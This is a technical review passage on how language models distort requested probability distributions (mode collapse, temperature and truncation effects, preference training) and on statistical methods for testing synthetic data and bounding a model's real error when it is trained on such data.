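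Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, in 100 separate calls for each value of p. The share of "1" stayed near zero until p reached one half and then jumped to nearly 100%, instead of rising in a straight line with p. A request for "1" 49% of the time therefore produced "0" almost every time. This effect outweighed even strong biases toward one answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" in 98% of calls when asked to make the two equally likely, but never when asked to choose "sun" 49% of the time.

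Reasoning didn't help in a gene-matching problem where the right policy was to pick gene A 40% of the time. All five models tested worked out the 40% and then almost never picked A. Yang and Zhang suspect the cause is training on questions with one correct answer, because the best policy for such questions is to always give the most likely answer. If the generator of medical notes behaved this way, asking for the condition in 1% of notes would lower its share from 0.2% to zero.

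### Eleven models and fifteen distributions

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, from GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025. The others were GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked each model for 1,000 samples from each of 15 distributions, including a biased coin, the bell curve and heavy-tailed distributions such as the Cauchy. They did this both in a single response and in 1,000 separate requests, at temperature 1 and without truncation. A model passed if a standard statistical test did not reject its samples at the 1% level, so a perfect sampler would fail about one time in a hundred.

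When the models gave all the samples in one response, the median model passed one of the 15 distributions (7%), and the best, GPT-4o, passed six (40%). When each sample was requested separately, ten of the 11 models passed none. Llama 4 Scout passed one, a coin meant to come up 1 on 70% of throws. Seven of the other models had an error of about 0.3 on that coin, the same as a model that always answers 1.

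For N separate requests, Zhao and colleagues write the expected Wasserstein distance between the samples and the target as

E(N) = Δ + O(N^(−1/2))

Δ is the distance between Q and P, a bias that stays the same however many samples are drawn. The second term is sampling noise, which shrinks as one over the square root of N, so quadrupling N halves it. In the medical example, the share of notes on the condition is 0.8 percentage points too low. In 100 notes drawn from P, that share would typically vary by about one point, enough to hide the error. In 10,000 notes, it would vary by about 0.1 points, and the error would be obvious.

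Zhao and colleagues also report that the distance rose slowly with N even for separate requests. This is inconsistent with the formula, since one request can't depend on how many others there are, so chance or some change in the service may be responsible. In a single response the samples do depend on each other, and the error first fell, as later samples made up for earlier ones, and then grew once the list passed about 1,000 items.

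With 1,000 samples, a test can reject a distribution for a fairly small error, so the pass rates don't show how much damage to expect. Two practical tasks give a better idea. Six of the models wrote 1,000 medical exam questions each, with an instruction to distribute the correct answers evenly among A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of them at C and 4.5% at A, while GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D. The same six models then wrote 1,000 image prompts each, describing a person in a coat. Their instructions gave target proportions for gender and race, taken from the US census, along with a bell curve for height and an even split among seven coat colours. Some of the results were:

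| | Target | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men (%) | 49.5 | 75.0 | 60.4 | 29.3 | 31.7 | 2.8 | 21.3 |
| White (%) | 57.5 | 41.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 70.5 | 51.3 | 45.0 |
| Hispanic (%) | 20.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 27.1 | 6.5 | 42.9 | 10.3 |
| Asian (%) | 6.5 | 33.5 | 28.5 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 4.7 | 29.1 |
| Other race (%) | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
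| Standard deviation of height (cm) | 10.0 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Green coats (%) | 14.3 | 54 | 28 | 28 | 96 | 55 | 29 |

The errors differ in direction from model to model, so a correction that suits one model would make another worse. The smallest racial group almost disappeared in every model's output. Zhao and colleagues also tested five models on four attributes, asking for one attribute at a time, and only one of the 20 combinations passed.

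### Why another study found the opposite

A few months earlier, *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Pournemat, Rezaei et al., 2025) described sampling as a surprising strength of larger models. Samples from Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini were closer to the target distribution than samples from Python's random number generator.

The difference comes from the protocol. Pournemat and colleagues listed in the prompt how often each of 12 to 54 outcomes had occurred, and asked for between 84 and 378 samples in one response. A random sample of that size always deviates somewhat from the target proportions. A model given the counts can match them more closely by writing each outcome about as often as it should appear. Their checks support this reading. The samples within a response were correlated, and when they asked GPT-4.1-mini for one sample per prompt, it favoured the common outcomes and rarely produced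 the rare ones.

In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) examined the next-token probabilities of models writing lists of this kind. In some models, including Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, the most likely number at each step usually had a probability above 0.9, even when no number was supposed to make up more than 20% of the list. The finished lists still came fairly close to the target, though most models wrote common numbers too often and rare ones not often enough.

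For synthetic data, matching the target proportions exactly is as good as sampling at random, and often better. But 10,000 medical notes won't fit in one response, and splitting them across responses can make the proportions wrong again. Suppose each response contains ten notes and the condition should appear in 1% of them. A model that matched the proportions as closely as possible within each response would never include the condition, because the expected count of 0.1 rounds to zero, and the whole set would then contain no notes on it. Yang and Zhang observed something close to this when they asked models for ten answers per call, with a 15% target for the answer "1". Most models gave exactly one "1" in most calls, and Qwen3 gave none in 98.8% of its calls.

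### Newer models

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UnpredictaBench*, tested more recent models on 448 problems. Some problems name a distribution, and others describe a random process or show a program. They drew 100 answers to each problem in separate calls and counted a failure only when the test's p-value fell below 0.0001, a far more lenient threshold than Zhao and colleagues used. The best model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, passed 32.64%. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, passed 15.18%, fewer than the much older GPT-4o with 23.90%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, passed 4.70%. These figures are for models with reasoning switched off. Switching it on for four models raised their pass rates by at most 3.5 percentage points on the text and code problems.

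When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave two answers per problem instead of 100, it passed 97.76%. Each answer was plausible on its own, and the error in the distribution showed only in a larger sample.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) included three Gemini models, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers told each model to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. An attacker who always targeted the least-inspected server would succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time against the models' actual choices, compared with 75% if each server were equally likely to be inspected. None of these audits covers the frontier models of late 2026, which may do better, although the results so far don't improve steadily with newer releases.

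### What the sampling settings do

For a choice between two options, temperature τ raises the odds to the power 1/τ. A 90/10 split has odds of 9 to 1. At a temperature of 0.7, the odds become 9^(1/0.7), or about 23 to 1, which is a split of about 96/4. The effect compounds over several choices. If a note involves three independent 90/10 choices, the share of notes with all three less common options falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 14,000.

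Top-p truncation at 0.95 would keep both options in the original 90/10 split, because the common one has less than 95% of the probability. But most software applies the temperature first, and a temperature of 0.7 raises the common option to 96%, so truncation then removes the other. Gu, De and colleagues used the recommended settings for the Qwen3 models, a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 20. In a two-way choice, those settings remove any option with a probability below about 15%.

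Turning truncation off and using a temperature of 1 avoids this loss, but it doesn't correct probabilities that were already wrong. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's log-probabilities for the top two options differed by more than 14 nats on some targets, which means odds of over a million to one. Flattening those odds to a 70/30 split would take a temperature of 14/log(0.7/0.3), or about 17, and the interface allows at most 2. A higher temperature also makes every other token in the text more random. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o's long lists were unreadable for three of the 15 distributions at a temperature of 1.2.

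Raising the temperature moderately can help a little. On the text and code problems in *UnpredictaBench*, Nemotron's pass rate was 5% at a temperature of 0.1, 20% at 0.7, 34% at 1.0 and 40% at 1.2. A temperature of 0.7 may suit writing fluent documents, but it is a poor choice when the outputs need to match stated proportions.

### The loss of variety in training

Much of the distortion arises after a model has learned to predict text. Developers usually fine-tune a chat model on example answers and then give it preference training, in which it learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Jang and colleagues measured OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released a version from every stage of training. Its average distance from the target was 0.24 before any fine-tuning, 0.32 after fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a final round of reinforcement learning.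 A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens of ordinary text and code did no worse than the original, so more training alone doesn't seem to be the cause.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes the effect of preference training to the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. In the standard model of preferences, the two rewards then differ by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With β at 0.1, a common setting, training multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.5^10, or about 58. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, the trained model gives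 A 98% of the time, although 40% of people prefer B. This is equivalent to sampling from people's preferences at a temperature of 0.1.

The preferences themselves may also be skewed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour typical wording even when choosing between equally correct answers, so collecting more preferences wouldn't restore variety.

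There is less agreement about the effect of the fine-tuning that comes before preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), summarising earlier work, says that fine-tuning preserves diversity and preference training reduces it, but OLMo 2 had already become a worse sampler after fine-tuning. Abaskohi and colleagues found that the chat versions of three small models passed slightly more problems than the original versions, which sometimes gave impossible values. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are too varied rather than too uniform, and that further fine-tuning can bring both kinds closer to the target diversity. A developer therefore can't assume that a given chat model errs in a particular direction.

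Training can also target the sampling error. Reinforcement learning normally scores each answer separately, but no single answer to "flip a coin" is right or wrong. Arabi and colleagues instead draw a group of answers and reward each one by the difference between its target probability and its frequency among the others, so outcomes that the model produces too rarely get a higher reward. A few GPU-hours of this training lowered their small model's probability of heads from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still about eight times the requested 0.005. The method also needs a finite list of outcomes with known probabilities, and a developer who has such a list can use a simpler remedy.

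### Drawing the attributes outside the model

Some methods try to get randomness from a model through the prompt alone. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has the model write a random-looking string and derive its choice from it. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such strings contain repeated patterns that bias the choice, and proposes comparing two strings instead. An ordinary random number generator avoids both the repeated patterns and the bias they cause.

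Gu, De and colleagues show that models can use random numbers well if the prompt supplies them. Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more correctly converted a supplied random number between 0 and 1 into a draw from a list or a bell curve. Letting a model run its own code was less reliable. The code usually didn't set a seed, the number that determines a generator's sequence, and the environment seemed to start from the same state every time, so separate requests kept getting the same values.

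It is safer for the developer to use one random number generator for the whole data set and make every draw before any text is generated. For the medical notes, a program makes 10,000 draws, each with a 1% chance of selecting the rare condition and a 99% chance of selecting some other condition. This typically gives 100 notes on the rare condition, give or take about ten. If the exact number matters, the program can instead assign the condition to exactly 100 notes and shuffle the order. Each prompt then contains an assigned value, such as "write a note about a patient with this condition", and no probabilities.

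If several attributes matter, the program has to draw them together. Drawing age, sex and diagnosis separately would get each proportion right and still produce records of pregnant men. The developer therefore needs a table of how often the combinations occur, or real records to draw them from. The program can set some attributes after the model has written the text. For example, it can shuffle the four options of an exam question, which completely removes any bias in the position of the correct answer.

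The last step is to check that each text matches its assignment, using a person, a set of rules or another model. If a note fails, the developer should ask again with the same assigned values, because discarding failures without replacing them brings back the bias, as filtering can. For example, if 30% of the notes on the rare condition fail and only 2% of the others do, discarding the failures lowers the condition's share from 1% to about 0.7%. A checker that wrongly detects the condition in 1% of the other notes would report a share of about 2% even if every note matched its assignment, so developers should compare each note with its assignment and not rely on the checker's total.

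The chain rule for KL divergence shows what this procedure guarantees. Writing a for the listed attributes and x for the full text,

KL(P‖Q) = KL(P(a)‖Q(a)) + average over a of KL(P(x|a)‖Q(x|a))

where the average is over P. If the table of attributes is right and every text complies, the first term is zero. If a fraction δ of the texts don't comply, the total variation distance between the attribute distributions is at most δ. Even a δ of 1% could include every note on the rare condition, so compliance needs a separate check for each rare value.

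The second term remains, and it covers everything that nobody assigned. A developer who fixes the diagnosis still leaves the patient's name, the order of the symptoms and the doctor's phrasing to the model. What is left unassigned can matter a lot, as a test by Jang and colleagues shows. For each survey question, they drew 100 real respondents and gave the model their race, sex, age, education, income and party, so the demographic mix was right by construction. The answers were still no closer to the survey than those from a general set of personas. When they called the model 50 times for each pairing of a general persona with a question, 57% of the pairings produced the same answer every time. Randomly varying the order of the options and the wording of the question reduced the distance from the survey from 0.46 to 0.36.

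## Testing whether samples match the target

A developer can also draw samples from a generator and test them against the target. A statistical test measures how surprising the samples would be if Q equaled P. If they are surprising enough, the test rejects the match. If not, the generator may match the target, or the sample may be too small to reveal a difference.

Suppose the developer of the medical notes draws 300 of them and rejects the match if none concerns the rare condition. If the generator produced such notes at the correct rate of 1%, the sample would contain none about 5% of the time, and the test would raise a false alarm. At the generator's actual rate of 0.2%, the sample would contain none about 55% of the time, so the test would catch the fault in about 55% of attempts. If the developer instead draws 1,000 notes and rejects the match when four or fewer concern the condition,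 the test catches the fault about 95% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 3%.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. No generator matches its target exactly, so with enough samples a test will reject every generator, including those whose errors are harmless.

### How many samples a test needs

*The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes three versions of the problem. In identity testing, the developer knows the probability of every outcome under P and has samples from Q. In two-sample testing, the developer has only samples from P and Q, as is usual with real data. Both tests must distinguish the case where Q equals P from the case where Q is at least ε away from P. Tolerant testing allows for harmless errors by accepting any Q within a smaller distance of P, such as ε/2.

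The table gives the number of samples each test needs for n possible outcomes, leaving out constant factors. The tolerant test accepts distances up to ε/2.

| Test | Samples needed | n = 10,000, ε = 0.1 | n = 2^100, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | √n/ε² | 10^4 | 10^17 |
| Two-sample | the larger of √n/ε² and n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) | 10^4 | 2.5 × 10^21 |
| Tolerant | n/(ε² log n) | 10^5 | 2 × 10^30 |

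The square root comes from the birthday problem. If all n outcomes are equally likely, repeats start to appear once the sample has about √n items. If Q uses only half the outcomes, repeats are twice as common. Counting repeats can therefore reveal the mismatch even though the sample contains only a small fraction of the outcomes.

Records with 100 yes-or-no attributes have 2^100 possible values. The square root of that is 2^50, so even a crude identity test needs about 10^15 samples, and dividing by ε² raises the number further. These figures are for the worst case, in which nothing is known about how the attributes depend on each other.

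A tolerant test can also fail to detect that rare cases are underrepresented. The generator that omits four fifths of the notes on the rare condition is only 0.008 from the target in total variation distance, so a test that tolerates a distance of 0.05 should accept it.

### Limiting the test to certain questions

Testing becomes feasible if the developer decides in advance which differences matter. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) starts with a fixed class of yes-or-no questions about an example. For each question, the probability of "yes" may differ between P and Q, and the fooling distance is the largest such difference in the class. If the class contains every possible question, this is the total variation distance. For a smaller class, about d/ε² samples are enough, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples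 that the questions can divide into "yes" and "no" in every possible way.

One example concerns patients with a certain disease, each described by yes-or-no features. The test looks for a small decision tree that picks out a subgroup more common among these patients than in the reference population.

For the records with 100 attributes, the developer might allow every question about the values of up to three attributes, such as "is the patient over 65, diabetic and not on insulin?" There are about 1.3 million such questions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, implies that 89,000 samples are enough to estimate all the answers to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. An unrestricted identity test with ε = 0.01 would need about 10^19 samples.

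However, two different distributions can have a fooling distance of zero. Suppose two attributes are independent coin flips and a third is "yes" exactly when they differ. Any two of the three are independent, so tests that use only pairs of attributes can't distinguish these records from three separate coin flips. Bun and colleagues show that a restricted class can capture the whole total variation distance if both distributions belong to a simple enough family, such as those that a small decision tree can describe, but nobody has shown that medical notes belong to such a family.

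### Column comparisons and classifiers

Developers of synthetic tables usually compare each column with its real counterpart and then compare pairs of columns. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring the Dependency Gap*, tested these checks on a table made by drawing each column independently from the real values. This kept each column's distribution but removed all relationships between columns. The table still scored 0.69 to 0.79 out of 1 on the standard pairwise measure. Classifiers trained on such tables became much worse at finding the rarer class. Their F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of flagged cases that are correct, fell by 0.38 to 0.61.

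A developer can test all the columns together by training a classifier to tell real rows from synthetic ones. The developer mixes equal numbers of both, trains the classifier on some of the rows, and measures its accuracy, a, on the rest. Apart from sampling error, the total variation distance between the real and synthetic distributions is at least 2a − 1, so 75% accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.5. An accuracy of 50% doesn't show that the distributions match, since a better classifier might tell them apart.

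The result depends heavily on the classifier. In Zhang's tests, the bad table scored between 0.978 and 0.998 out of 1 with logistic regression, which developers commonly use. Those scores mean it was almost indistinguishable from real data. Gradient-boosted trees, which can use combinations of columns, separated it from real data with an AUC of 0.956 to 0.995. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random real row above a random synthetic one, so guessing would give 0.5. *TabDLM* (2026) reports that replacing logistic regression with stronger classifiers lowered the score of every generator it compared.

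Even the best classifier is a poor way to find a rare fault. For the medical notes, the highest possible accuracy is 50.4%, and distinguishing that from guessing would take about 60,000 held-out notes. A developer who already suspects the rare condition can find the fault by counting how often the condition appears in 1,000 notes.

A classifier can also tell real and synthetic samples apart by differences that hardly matter. Odunlami and colleagues had four recent image generators recreate photographs of big cats and bears from written descriptions. A neural network told the real and synthetic images apart almost perfectly, although many of the synthetic ones looked like photographs. They then trained 90 network designs on the synthetic images alone. For each generator, a design's error on synthetic test images predicted its error on real ones well, with r² as high as 0.92. The differences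 the classifier detected therefore didn't make the synthetic images useless for training.

### FID, precision and recall

The usual score for generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. An image classifier called Inception converts each image into 2,048 numbers. FID compares the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of those numbers in the two sets:

FID = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + trace(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^(1/2))

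A lower FID is better, and it is zero whenever the two sets have the same mean and covariance, even if they differ in other ways. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, adjusted 512 images of random noise to match the mean and covariance of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 real photographs that Chen had set aside.

Those photographs scored so badly because FID depends heavily on sample size. On another image collection, Chen compared real images with other real images and got an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. An FID therefore means little without the score of an equally large set of real images. Chen proposes a permutation test instead, which shuffles the labels "real" and "synthetic" many times and checks how often the shuffled sets differ as much as the originals. For the noise images,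 none of the 499 shuffles produced a difference that large.

A developer who trains a generator to lower its FID may also exploit the score's weaknesses. *AdvFD* (2026) describes a pattern of visible noise that reduced FID from 3.31 to 2.56 when added to generated images.

Another common complaint is that FID can get worse as individual images get better. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) shows this happening when developers increase guidance, a setting that makes a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely. But strong guidance also reduces variety, so a worse FID may be correct if the aim is to match the target distribution. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, found that for widely varied image collections, FID tracks coverage of the real images more closely than the quality of each image.

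Precision and recall measure quality and coverage separately. In the common version, each real example gets a sphere that reaches to its k-th nearest real neighbour, and precision is the share of synthetic examples that fall inside at least one sphere. Recall swaps the two sets and is the share of real examples that fall inside at least one sphere around a synthetic example. A single real outlier can inflate precision because its nearest neighbours are far away, which makes its sphere very large. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (a 2025 work on evaluating generated motion) gives an example where this produces a perfect precision of 1.

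Recall is a weak check on proportions. In 10,000 synthetic medical notes, the spheres around the 20 notes on the rare condition might contain all 100 real notes on it, and recall for that condition would then be 100%. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested for almost exactly this fault. Their real data had ten clusters, and they removed nine from the synthetic data, either one at a time or by shrinking all nine together. The standard recall measure responded properly when the clusters vanished one at a time, but not when they shrank together.

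Räisä and colleagues ran 14 such checks on 12 measures of quality and coverage, and every measure failed many of them. All 12 had trouble detecting a large difference in one attribute when many other attributes were identical. The researchers conclude that none of the measures can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms, though a flawed measure may still help to choose between generators.

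### MAUVE for text

MAUVE is a widely used score for generated text. A language model converts each real and synthetic text into a list of numbers, and an algorithm groups the texts into clusters. MAUVE then compares the shares of real and synthetic texts in each cluster. It uses KL divergences from mixtures of the two, which keeps the result finite even when a cluster has no texts of one kind. The best possible score is 1. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), MAUVE agrees with human judgments in several respects, such as higher scores for larger models, but scores can be compared fairly only if they were computed with the same settings.

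Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, show how much the score depends on its settings. With the usual one cluster per ten texts, the score for a single model was still changing at 5,000 texts. The standard version also failed to detect random tokens at the start of the texts, because it represents each text by the language model's internal state at the last token. Averaging the states over all tokens fixes this, but the score then falls almost to zero when only 10% of the text is stray tokens, so it can't distinguish moderate from severe damage.

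Some developers instead measure how predictable the generated texts are to another language model, which doesn't involve the target. When Kornhardt and colleagues replaced more and more of a sample with copies of a single text, the predictability score improved.

### Checking for copies

A generator that copied its training records would score well on all these measures if the developer compared its output with those records. The comparison therefore needs real data that was not used to train the generator.

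Developers can also use held-out data to check directly for copying. They measure the distance from each synthetic record and each held-out real record to the nearest training record. If the synthetic records are closer to the training data than the held-out ones are, the generator may be copying. A common rule compares the 5th percentiles of the two sets of distances.

Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, applied this rule to three generators on three datasets. In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed. They then tried to infer from the synthetic data whether a given person's record had been in the training set, and for some unusual records they reached an AUC above 0.8. They conclude that the check catches only severe copying, such as a dataset made up mostly of copies.

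The check can also raise false alarms. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that if real records cluster tightly, a good synthetic record will be close to one of them whether or not the generator copied it. *CoRTeC* (2026) reports that one language model's output was unusually close to its training rows, but a further check showed that the rows were just typical. Deleting such rows would make the most common cases too rare.

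### Types that never appear

The most direct check on the tail is to list rare types and count them. If a type has probability p under Q, the chance that n independent samples contain none of it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a type never appears in n samples, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 samples and no cases, the developer can say only that the rate is below 0.1%, because no finite sample can prove that it is zero. The type might be outside the support of Q, or it might come up once in every 2,000 samples.

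None of the 500 Australian notes concerned a patient under 18. If the notes are independent, this puts an upper limit of 0.6% on the share of the generator's notes that concern children, which is enough to show that it underrepresents them for any practice where they account for more than 0.6% of visits. But 500 notes are too few to show whether the generator underrepresents a disease that affects one patient in 100,000.

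The limit is higher if the developer checks many types at once. If 100 types are all missing, the limit that holds for all of them together with 95% confidence is about 7.6/n. The developer also needs to know each type's real rate, which is often harder because real data are scarce. A type with a rate of 1 in 10,000 appears about 100 times in a million real records, enough to estimate its rate to within about 20%. Ten thousand real records would contain about one case, which is too few to estimate the rate well.

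### Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

Developers can directly measure how well a downstream model will work by training it on synthetic data and evaluating it on real data that neither the generator nor the model has seen. For comparison, they train the same kind of model on real data and evaluate it on the same test set. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) reports the ratio of the two scores, averaged over three kinds of model, so 1 means the synthetic data worked as well as the real data. The two training sets should be the same size, because otherwise a difference in scores could come from the amount of data as well as its quality.

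The test data must be real. To show why, Odunlami and colleagues deliberately trained classifiers on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with wrong ones. The classifiers did well on synthetic test images and badly on real ones, so a developer with only synthetic test data would have missed the problem. Ordinary training would almost certainly not produce such a classifier, but a synthetic test set can't rule one out.

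Real test data can be expensive, so Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study how to use as few examples as possible in *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* They compare a model trained on real data with one trained on the same data plus synthetic data. One of the tests they consider works like a series of bets that the synthetic data help. The developer starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes part of it on each new test example. The staked money grows if the model trained with synthetic data has the lower loss on that example, and shrinks if it has the higher loss. If the synthetic data don't help on average, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The developer can therefore check the total after every example and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

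Tao and colleagues also propose a faster test, which assumes that synthetic data never do harm on average and that useless data are equally likely to help or hurt by any given amount. If those assumptions are wrong, data that don't help may pass the test.

A good result applies only to the task and kind of model tested. It doesn't show that Q equals P, and a balanced dataset that is far from P may score better than a faithful one. *SDQM* (2025), which uses this method to judge synthetic images for object detection, notes that the score also depends on how well the real test images reflect the conditions of use.

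An average score can also hide failure on rare cases. If 1% of patients have the rare condition, a model that misdiagnoses all of them loses only one percentage point of accuracy. The developer can score those patients separately, but a test set of 2,000 real notes would contain only about 20 from them. If the model got 16 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on the condition would run from about 56% to 94%.

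## What a mismatch does to a model trained only on synthetic data

A developer without real test data can measure a model's error only on synthetic data. The real error can be higher, by an amount that depends on the mismatch between P and Q. In the simplest case, P and Q share a labelling rule, so an example has the same correct label whichever distribution it comes from. Two short calculations then give an upper bound on the real error.

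### Two bounds on the real error

Let e(x) be the probability that the model labels example x wrongly. Then

real error = Σ P(x)e(x)

synthetic error = Σ Q(x)e(x)

The real error exceeds the synthetic error by Σ (P(x) − Q(x))e(x). This sum is largest when the model is always wrong on examples that are more common in P and always right on the others. It then equals the total variation distance, so

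real error ≤ synthetic error + TV(P, Q)

For the second bound, write P(x) as Q(x) times the density ratio. If the ratio never exceeds r,

real error ≤ r × synthetic error

In the medical example, the total variation distance is 0.008 and the largest density ratio is 5. If a diagnostic model has a synthetic error of 1%, the first bound limits its real error to 1.8% and the second limits it to 5%. The real error could reach 5% only if every mistake fell on notes about the rare condition, which is impossible because these make up only 0.2% of the synthetic notes. It could reach about 1.8% if the model got all of those notes wrong and made its other mistakes elsewhere. The second bound is tighter when the synthetic error is below 0.2%. At 0.05%, for example, it limits the real error to 0.25%, while the first bound limits it to 0.85%.

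These overall figures are small because the condition is rare. To guarantee an error of at most 10% among patients who have it, the developer would need a synthetic error of 0.02% or less. If the generator had produced the condition at the right rate, 0.1% would have been enough.

### When the generator covers the whole target

Odunlami and colleagues study how fast the real error falls as the developer adds synthetic training data. They measure the excess error, which is the error beyond that of the best possible classifier. (Even the best classifier makes mistakes if some notes fit two diagnoses.) With n training examples from the target itself, their bound is, up to a constant factor,

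excess error ≤ √(a + c/√n)

Here a measures how far the best model of the chosen type is from the true label probabilities, and c depends mainly on how flexible that type is. If a is zero, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

Odunlami and colleagues prove that the same rate holds for synthetic training data if the density ratio has an upper limit r. In the proof, r multiplies everything under the square root. With a ratio of 5, the developer of the medical notes would need 25 times as many synthetic notes as real ones to get the same bound. The developer could probably use fewer in practice, since five times as many notes would already contain the right number on the rare condition. If the ratio has no upper limit but its square has a finite average over Q, the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as much data.

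More data can't reduce a. A model that is too simple to get every case right will fit the common cases at the expense of the rare condition, because each mistake on that condition counts for only about a fifth as much in training as it should.

To test the theorem, the researchers drew real points from a ring and synthetic points from a disk that contained it. They trained 100 small networks on each kind of data and tested all of them on real points. The error fell at a similar rate for both, but with few training points, the networks trained on synthetic data varied much more because, by chance, very few of those points might land in the ring. The researchers recommend generating many more synthetic examples than the number of real examples one would collect.

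Developers can rarely verify that a generator covers its target. A GAN turns a short list of random numbers into an image with far more values, so its outputs probably lie on a thin surface within the space of all images. A diffusion model may give every image a positive density, but if some densities are tiny, the density ratio can be too large for the bound to be useful.

### When the generator leaves gaps

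The 500 Australian notes described earlier include no patient under 18. One model might diagnose both adults and children correctly, while another is right about adults but wrong about every child. If the generator never produces notes about children, both models will give the same diagnoses on all its notes, so the developer cannot tell which model they have, however much synthetic data they generate.

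Odunlami and colleagues prove this for partial coverage in general. Any sufficiently flexible type of model includes one that comes close to both the lowest possible error on synthetic data and the highest possible error on the uncovered part of P. The total variation bound still limits how much the overall error can increase. If children made up 15% of visits and the notes matched in every other way, the real error could exceed the synthetic error by at most 15 percentage points.

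That limit disappears when the two supports don't overlap. Suppose again that every synthetic note ends with a stray space and no real note does. A model could give the right diagnosis when a note ends with the space and a wrong one otherwise. Its error would be 0% on synthetic notes and 100% on real ones, although the Wasserstein distance between the two sets is one keystroke. A small Wasserstein distance therefore doesn't limit the error on real notes without some further condition on the model.

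### Why smoothness restores a guarantee

The stray-space model works only because its answer flips when a single character changes. A Lipschitz condition rules this out by limiting how much a function's output can change per unit of distance between inputs. Odunlami and colleagues apply the condition to the model's score, whose sign determines its predicted label, and to the true log-odds of the label, whose sign gives the best possible answer.

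Suppose the model labels a synthetic example correctly with a score of 3, the true log-odds there are 2, and the score and the log-odds can each change by at most 4 per unit of distance. The model's answer can't change within a distance of 3/4, and the best answer can't change within 2/4, so the model gives the best possible answer for every real example less than half a unit away. In the theorem, every correctly labelled synthetic example has a ball around it with a radius calculated this way. The excess real error is at most the share of real examples outside all the balls, even if no real example is identical to a synthetic one.

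With slightly different assumptions, the Wasserstein distance W also becomes useful again:

excess error ≤ √(a + c/√n + L·W)

again up to a constant factor, where L grows with the steepness of both the model and the labelling rule. A developer can lower L by forcing the model to change more slowly, but a slower model may fit the true labels less well, which raises a. The developer also doesn't know how steep the true labelling rule is. In medical notes it may be very steep, since adding the word "no" before "evidence of fracture" reverses the correct label.

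### The worst case and the typical case

In the worst case, a classifier can do well on realistic synthetic images and fail on almost all real ones, as an experiment with the big cats and bears described earlier shows. Odunlami and colleagues generated 32,200 synthetic images of these animals with FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0, as counterparts to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They deliberately trained classifiers with correct labels on synthetic images and wrong labels on real ones. These classifiers had error rates of up to 0.5% on synthetic images and up to 99.25% on real ones.

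The result also suggests that the supports of real and synthetic images barely overlap. If they overlapped substantially, no classifier could fit both the correct and the wrong labels in the shared region.

Ordinary training on synthetic data includes no wrongly labelled real images. Among the 90 network designs trained that way, those with higher error on synthetic images tended to have higher error on real ones. A developer could therefore use synthetic test images to choose between designs. The correlation is much weaker evidence of how well the chosen design will work, because it would still be perfect if every design's real error were 20 points above its synthetic error.

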